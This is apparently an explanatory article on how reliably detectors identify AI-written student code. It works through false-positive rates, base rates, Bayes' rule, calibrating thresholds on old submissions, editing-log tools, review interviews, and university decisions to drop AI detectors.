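If a model rewrites a student's whole program, the result would look much the same to the detector as a program the model wrote from the assignment alone. The token ratio flagged 74% of the human files that a model had rewritten and 79% of the files that a model had written from a specification. Detectors with a separate category for mixed files don't reliably solve this, since the best one in *AICD Bench* labelled 58% of hybrid files as fully AI-generated.

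Xu and colleagues count every flag on a refactored file as correct because a model changed part of it. Whether a teacher should agree depends on the course rules. Suppose that in a class of 200, 20 students hand in wholly AI-written programs, 80 have AI tidy programs they wrote themselves, and 100 use no AI. If its rates held, the 16-line block score would flag 15 of the wholly AI-written programs, 26 of the tidied ones and one of those written without AI, a total of 42.

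| Course rule | Programs that break the rule | Correct flags | Precision | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI use of any kind | 100 | 41 of 42 | 98% | 1% | 59% |
| AI may tidy a student's own code | 20 | 15 of 42 | 36% | 15% | 25% |

Both rows use the same detector, threshold and student programs. Under the stricter rule, nearly every flag is correct, but the detector misses most students who broke the rule. Under the more permissive rule, it catches most students who broke the rule, but almost two thirds of those it flags had followed it. A published false-positive rate of 1% applies only to the stricter rule.

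Some courses might prefer to let AI write up to a set share of a program, such as a fifth, but no detector described here can enforce such a limit. The line scores are too inaccurate to measure the share, and the file scores barely differ between a program that is 30% AI and one that is 50% AI. The share of lines is also a poor measure of who did the work. In a maze solver, for example, the student may have written 40 lines that read and print the grid, while a model wrote the six-line recursive function that finds the path.

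A teacher who lets students tidy their code with AI can measure how this affects a detector before relying on it. The teacher would take submissions from before ChatGPT, have a current model tidy them in the way the course allows, and run the detector on the results at its usual threshold. Students wrote all of the original programs, so the share flagged is the detector's false-positive rate for students who follow the rule. If it flags 30 of 100, the teacher can't treat a flag as a sign that a student broke the rule.

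## What a flag proves about one student

The probability that a model wrote a flagged submission depends on both the detector's error rates and the share of all submissions that are AI-generated.

Bayes' rule combines these figures. In terms of odds:

odds after a flag = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [TPR / FPR]

Suppose students hand in 500 programs in a course that bans AI, and models wrote 50 of them. The detector has a TPR of 48% at a 1% FPR, about the best average that Xu and colleagues measured on AI-involved files. It flags 24 of the 50 AI programs and, on average, 4.5 of the 450 human ones, so a flagged program has an 84% probability of being AI-written. The flag multiplies the odds that a program is AI-written by 48, from 1 to 9 before the detector runs to 5.3 to 1 afterward.

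| Base rate | FPR | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision | AI share of unflagged programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 24 | 4.5 | 84% | 6% |
| 10% | 5% | 24 | 22.5 | 52% | 6% |
| 45% | 1% | 108 | 2.75 | 98% | 30% |
| 45% | 5% | 108 | 13.75 | 89% | 31% |

The FPR can reach 5% at the same threshold if the course's honest programs look more like AI code than the honest programs the developers tested. Unlike loosening the threshold, this doesn't catch more AI code. With a 10% base rate, the teacher would see about 46 flags instead of 28 and couldn't tell from the scores that nearly half were wrong.

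At a base rate of 45%, most flags are correct even with the higher FPR, because there are fewer honest students to flag by mistake. The detector also misses so many AI-written programs that they make up nearly a third of the programs it doesn't flag, so the absence of a flag is weak evidence that a student didn't use AI.

These percentages apply when the teacher knows nothing else about the student. If a student has done well in supervised labs, and 2% of such students use AI, a flag at the 1% FPR raises the probability that this student used AI to only 49%.

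### How common is banned AI use?

Nobody has a reliable base rate for AI cheating in programming courses. *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (Delphino, 2025) surveyed an online master's class of about 120 students at Georgia Tech. Of the 49 who gave usable answers, 14 (29%) admitted that they had at some point used AI to generate code for an assignment when the professor didn't allow it. But the survey was a small pilot, and students chose whether to answer. The share for the whole class could be anywhere from about 12%, if none of the other students had done it, to about 71%, if all of them had.

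The question also covered every programming assignment a student had ever done. Someone who used AI once counted as much as someone who used it every week, so the share of submissions that involved AI was probably lower than the share of students who had used it.

Figures from investigations are just as far apart. Vahid and colleagues sanctioned 10% of their students over three terms for all kinds of cheating, while the reviewers at Purdue flagged 45.7% of theirs in one semester. These figures also count students instead of submissions, and the Purdue figure depends on the reviewers' judgment.

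The base rate can be even higher in courses that allow AI. *Code Is Cheap. Show Me the Talk* (2026) describes a visualization course in which teams reported some AI use in 25 of 38 submissions for one assignment and 17 of 39 for the next. The course gave extra credit for disclosure, which may have raised both numbers.

A teacher can estimate the base rate from the share of submissions that the detector flags:

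base rate = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If the detector flags 5.7% of the class, with a TPR of 48% and an FPR of 1%, the estimated base rate is (5.7 − 1)/(48 − 1), or 10%. But if the detector detects only 25% of these students' AI-generated code, the same 5.7% implies a base rate of about 20%. The estimate's accuracy depends on the TPR and FPR, and a teacher rarely knows the TPR.

### Thirteen assignments instead of one

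An honest student's chance of being falsely flagged grows with each assignment checked. If the errors are independent, a 1% FPR gives a 12% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.99¹³) over 13 assignments, the number in Purdue's course. In a class of 200 honest students, about 24 would get at least one.

The errors aren't independent, because a student's habits carry over from one assignment to the next. Someone who formats every file automatically, or who always writes list comprehensions, gives the detector the same misleading features each time. In a hypothetical class of 200 honest students, 20 have such habits. The detector flags 8% of their programs and 0.2% of everyone else's, so the average false positive rate is still about 1%.

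| | Independent errors | 20 students with recurring habits |
|---|---|---|
| Honest students with at least one flag | 24 | 18 |
| Honest students with three or more flags | 0.05 | 1.6 |

In the second case, fewer honest students get any flags, but far more get several. A teacher who assumed the flags were independent would regard three as close to proof of AI use, since an honest class of this size would have a student with that many only about once in 20 terms. If students' habits recur across assignments, one or two students in every class would reach three flags without using AI.

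For the same reason, a teacher can't multiply the odds by 48 for every new flag. Repeated flags are good evidence that the student's code is unusual, but a teacher can't tell from them whether the cause is a model or a habit. An older program the student wrote under supervision is more useful, because if it has the same features, the student's own style probably explains the flags.

### How many human programs a test needs

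A detector that flags no human programs in a small test may still have a high FPR. If its true FPR is p, the chance that it flags none of n human programs is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 18 programs, the number in Djire's test, a detector with a true FPR of 15% would flag none of them about 5% of the time. By the usual 95% standard, zero false flags on 18 programs rules out only FPRs above about 15%.

A teacher needs about 300 human-written programs, with no false flags, to rule out a false-flag rate above 1% with 95% confidence. A detector with a 1% rate would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of flagging none of them. If the detector flags none of n programs, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/n. If it flags one, the teacher needs about 470 programs to support the same claim.

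The calculation assumes that the programs are independent. Ten programs from each of 30 students provide less evidence than one program from each of 300 students, since the detector may classify all of one student's programs the same way. 300 answers to a single exercise can establish the rate only for that exercise.

### Setting a threshold on the course's old submissions

Courses that keep old submissions can run such a test and set the threshold themselves:

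1. Collect answers to the same assignment from before language models were available, leaving out any that the detector saw in training.
2. Remove names, duplicates and starter code, and run the detector on what remains.
3. Set the threshold so that it flags the share of these programs that the course is willing to accept, such as 4 of 400.
4. Check the threshold on old submissions from a different year.

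Step 4 matters because, even after step 3, the true FPR could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.5%. The estimate is based on only four programs.

*Changes in Coding Behavior and Performance Since the Introduction of LLMs* (2026) gives an example of a suitable archive. A cloud computing course at Carnegie Mellon University set the same task, with the same specification and 60 lines of starter code, in ten consecutive semesters from autumn 2020 to spring 2025. Students made 721 attempts. The study counts five semesters as before ChatGPT, but the fifth is autumn 2022, when ChatGPT came out and GitHub Copilot was already available. A careful teacher would leave that semester out, and the remaining four might not supply 300 programs.

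*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on one institution's admissions essays from before ChatGPT. Both had low false-positive rates when only the label "AI" counted as a flag. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when its "mixed" label also counted and the required confidence was lower. A teacher would therefore need to test the exact rule that will trigger a review, including which labels count. The study couldn't estimate a false-negative rate from the real essays, because nobody knew which later applicants had used AI.

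An old archive also can't show how often the detector flags honest students today. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran the same two detectors on abstracts of academic papers. Neither flagged any abstract from 2013–2015, but Pangram flagged 14.9% of those from 2023–2025 and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Some of the recent writers surely used AI, and others may write differently from people ten years ago, but the data can't separate the two groups. Old programming submissions go out of date in the same way.

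The FPR can also be much higher for one group of students than for the class as a whole. If 20 of the 400 old programs came from students with years of experience, and the detector flagged four of those and no others, the FPR is 1% for the class and 20% for that group.

### Who gets flagged wrongly

For code, the best-documented false positives involve students in beginner courses who already have programming experience and use untaught features. Racovan and colleagues add students repeating the course, who may use in week three what the class learns in week ten. This risk is greatest for detectors that count untaught features. Classifiers and likelihood scores may be affected differently, and none of the studies described here reports a separate false positive rate for repeaters.

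Students who use code formatters also risk being wrongly flagged, as Oedingen and colleagues showed. The risk is greater for students who use AI to tidy their own code, even where the course allows it.

The evidence on non-native speakers comes from essays. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) summarizes the best-known test, from 2023. Seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam, but made almost no errors on 88 essays by American eighth graders. *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026) still cites this result, although the detectors are now three years old. Topaz and Bahl also describe a 2026 test of four detectors, which found few false positives. That test covered only 160 documents, and the researchers still advised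 against using a detector as the sole evidence in high-stakes decisions.

None of these tests included programs, so the 61.3% is not an error rate for code. Python's keywords are the same whatever language a student speaks, so vocabulary varies less between programs than between essays. But comments and variable names are still in a human language, and a student may use stock phrases for them or have a translation tool write them. Whether these differences between code and essays raise or lower the FPR is unknown. A university could find out by comparing flag rates for native and non-native speakers on assignments submitted before ChatGPT's release.

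*From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) cites UK surveys in which women also reported more worry about false accusation than men did. This difference is a reason to explain a detection policy carefully, but it isn't evidence that detectors flag women more often.

### Records of how the student wrote the code

An editing record can confirm or clear a flag because it contains information that the finished program lacks. Provena, an extension for the editor Visual Studio Code, records keystrokes and file changes, so an instructor can replay how a program developed and see which parts the student typed, pasted or edited elsewhere. Provena also calculates typing speed and linearity, meaning how closely the student kept to writing from top to bottom.

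Pasting is weak evidence by itself. *I never knew what Provena did* (Tran, Brown and Price, 2027) describes an earlier logging tool whose plagiarism check flagged nearly every file, because students had pasted in the starter code for their assignments. Typing isn't proof of honesty either, since a student can copy an AI answer from a phone by hand. The paper reports that in one project, instructors found some students' work highly suspicious, and most of those students had typed it. Their short working time and linear editing still raised suspicion, though a confident student solving an easy exercise might leave a similar record.

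*Editrail* (Zhang, Jhou and colleagues, 2026) goes further by recording the AI use itself, with one extension for the editor and another that monitors ChatGPT in the browser. Its timeline of edits uses red for code the student pasted from AI, green for accepted autocompletions, and pink for typed code that closely resembles an AI answer.

In the test, 12 people, most of them teaching assistants or tutors, answered questions about which code came from AI and how programmers had changed it. Their average accuracy was 0.79 with Editrail and 0.31 with only the code and the chat logs. They took about the same time with each. Their own ratings of how well they understood the AI use didn't differ significantly, so the chat logs seem to have made them overconfident.

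These figures don't show how well Editrail would catch cheating, because the 20 programmers in the recordings had permission to use AI and used a tool that the system could monitor. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a determined student could get around Editrail. Nobody has published a false positive rate for accusations based on either system's records, and the instructors who used Provena didn't use it for accusations because its accuracy was still untested.

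### What students think of being recorded

Tran and colleagues surveyed an introductory Python course in spring 2026. It had 158 students, mainly engineering majors from outside computer science. The course required Provena and gave 10% of each homework grade for a working log. They analyzed 73 responses:

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| I trust the instructor to use the data fairly | 78% |
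| I would be happy to keep using Provena, if it had no bugs | 70% |
| It makes grading fairer | 67% |
| I understand what data it collects | 56% |
| It might mistake my normal habits for something suspicious | 50% |
| I felt pressure from being recorded | 22% |
| It made me less willing to experiment or make mistakes | 14% |

Students worried much more about being misjudged than about being watched. Some feared that reusing their own code or following the lecture slides too closely would look suspicious. One thought Provena might flag a program that was right on the first try. Others were glad to have a record that could prove their innocence.

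Fewer than half of the class took part, and students who disliked Provena may have been less likely to answer. The third author designed the tool, although he didn't code the responses. The course made no accusations based on the logs that term, and students' opinions could change if it did.

Tran and colleagues recommend telling students what the tool records and that it should capture messy, exploratory work. They advise instructors to treat a flag as the start of a conversation. The 14% matter here because beginners learn by trying things that don't work.

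### Questions about the code

A teacher can check a student's understanding in conversation, without recording software, by asking why a check is in the code, what would happen with an empty list, or how to change the program to meet a new requirement. In Zhang and colleagues' survey of 27 lead instructors at 15 universities, three said they did this. Twelve relied on signs in the code, such as advanced syntax. One instructor wrote, "We can't have any concrete evidence unless students confess."

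Asking a flagged student to explain their program can raise or lower the probability that they used AI. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of honest students can explain their program and 40% of AI users can. If a flagged student has a 52% chance of having used AI, a good explanation lowers it to 32%, and a failure to explain raises it to 86%. Questions are especially good at clearing students with earlier programming experience, who can easily explain the untaught feature that caused the flag. They are less fair to students who freeze under questioning, and less useful for catching those who studied the AI answer beforehand.

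Questions about a program test whether the student understands it, not who wrote it. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (Fowles, Falor and colleagues, 2026) describes a course at Utah State University that made understanding the goal. In autumn 2025, its 96 students could use AI freely, but after each weekly assignment they had to explain their program to a teaching assistant or the instructor in a 15-minute interview. The interview counted for 70% of the assignment grade.

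Students pasted in significantly more of their code than the year before, which suggests more AI use. Exam scores didn't change significantly from the two previous years, when the course had banned AI. The course also switched to recorded lectures and in-class exercises, so the interviews may not be the only reason scores held steady. The interviews took up to 24 hours of staff time per assignment. Holding the same interview for all 500 submissions in the example at the start would take 125 hours, while limiting it to the 28 or so flagged at a 1% FPR would take about seven.

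### Supervised work

A teacher may also compare a student's homework with work done under supervision, but Topaz and Bahl show that even a big gap can prove little about one person. In a spring 2026 economics course at Brown University, 59 students averaged 95.7 out of 100 on a take-home midterm and 48.8 on a supervised final. The correlation between students' two scores was only 0.06. Innocent explanations such as anxiety or a harder exam would lead one to expect a correlation of roughly 0.4 to 0.7.

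So something had nearly eliminated the correlation between scores on the two exams. AI answers on the midterm would do that, but so would a final that tested different skills. Topaz and Bahl conclude that you can't tell from the scores which of these happened or which students, if any, cheated.

Even without AI, students' supervised and unsupervised scores agree only loosely. Topaz and Bahl cite a study of 18 courses during the pandemic in which the two had a correlation of 0.59. Supervised scores accounted for only about a third of the variation in unsupervised scores, so many honest students must have done much better at home. A short supervised task based on the student's own submission, such as adding a feature to it, would be more informative than an exam grade because it tests the same material as the assignment.

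### What universities now do

Several universities have stopped using Turnitin's AI detector. The University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) lists unreliability and bias against non-native speakers among the reasons. Washington State University followed in February 2026. *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software* (Davis, 2026) lists six other large research universities that have banned the detector's use in misconduct cases, including Berkeley and Michigan State.

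Davis calculates that a 1% false positive rate would have meant about 1,485 false flags among the 148,547 pieces of work that the university checked in autumn 2024. This figure is slightly too high because it assumes that all the work was human-written. According to the hearing records, a third of the AI cases from 2023 to 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser had no evidence except a detector's output. Some of those students may have used AI, but the university couldn't show it.

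Some staff objected. *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, a post on the faculty senate's forum, criticises the change for coming mid-semester without warning. It also asks for more help with widespread AI use, particularly in online courses and writing-heavy programmes, where teachers have fewer chances to see students work.

Cancelling Turnitin's detector changes little for programming assignments, because the detector ignores code. Washington State's rule that no AI detector can be the sole support for a misconduct case matters more, because it also covers code detectors. Courts may also review such cases. *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*, a guide from the law firm Steptoe, describes a student who successfully sued Adelphi University after a professor relied on a Turnitin score of 100% for an essay.

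Other changes avoid having to determine who wrote the code. Topaz and Bahl report that scheduled take-home finals at Princeton fell from 168 in spring 2025 to 49 a year later. In the course that Tran and colleagues studied, instructors had largely stopped filing misconduct reports because they took too much time. Instead, they deducted marks for constructs they hadn't taught. This requires no proof of AI use, but honest students with prior programming experience also lose marks.

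### Should a detector choose whom to review?

The argument for detectors is that staff can't investigate everyone. In the first example, 24 of the 28 or so flagged programs were written by AI, compared with about three in 28 chosen at random. Racovan and colleagues defend Argus on these grounds and never treat its score as evidence of misconduct. Vahid and colleagues needed only one or two hours per case, and none of the 30 students who admitted cheating later contested it. A detector used to choose whom to investigate can be useful even if it is wrong fairly often, as long as a wrong flag leads to a short, friendly conversation.

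Opponents reply that a review can itself do harm. Topaz and Bahl cite interviews in which students who had been through cheating proceedings described them as "mess, stress and trauma". The same honest students may be reviewed repeatedly because their habits recur, while 26 of the 50 AI users in the example are never questioned. Karr and colleagues found an extreme version of this unfairness in prose, where detectors flagged 38% to 80% of abstracts that a model had only polished, but under 4% of AI rewrites that had been altered by a tool designed to evade detection.

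Goldbach, who used to build plagiarism detectors, points out that a copied paragraph has a source that people can examine at a hearing, while an AI detector gives a number without an explanation. A reviewer who has seen that number may read ordinary features of the code as confirmation that AI wrote it.

A course can reduce this last problem by mixing the flagged programs with an equal number of unflagged ones and hiding the scores from the reviewers. In the example, that would add about seven hours of interviews. If reviewers find the unflagged programs nearly as suspicious as the flagged ones, the detector isn't helping to choose whom to interview. The extra interviews would also turn up some students who used AI but weren't flagged, and being called in would no longer mark a student as a suspect.
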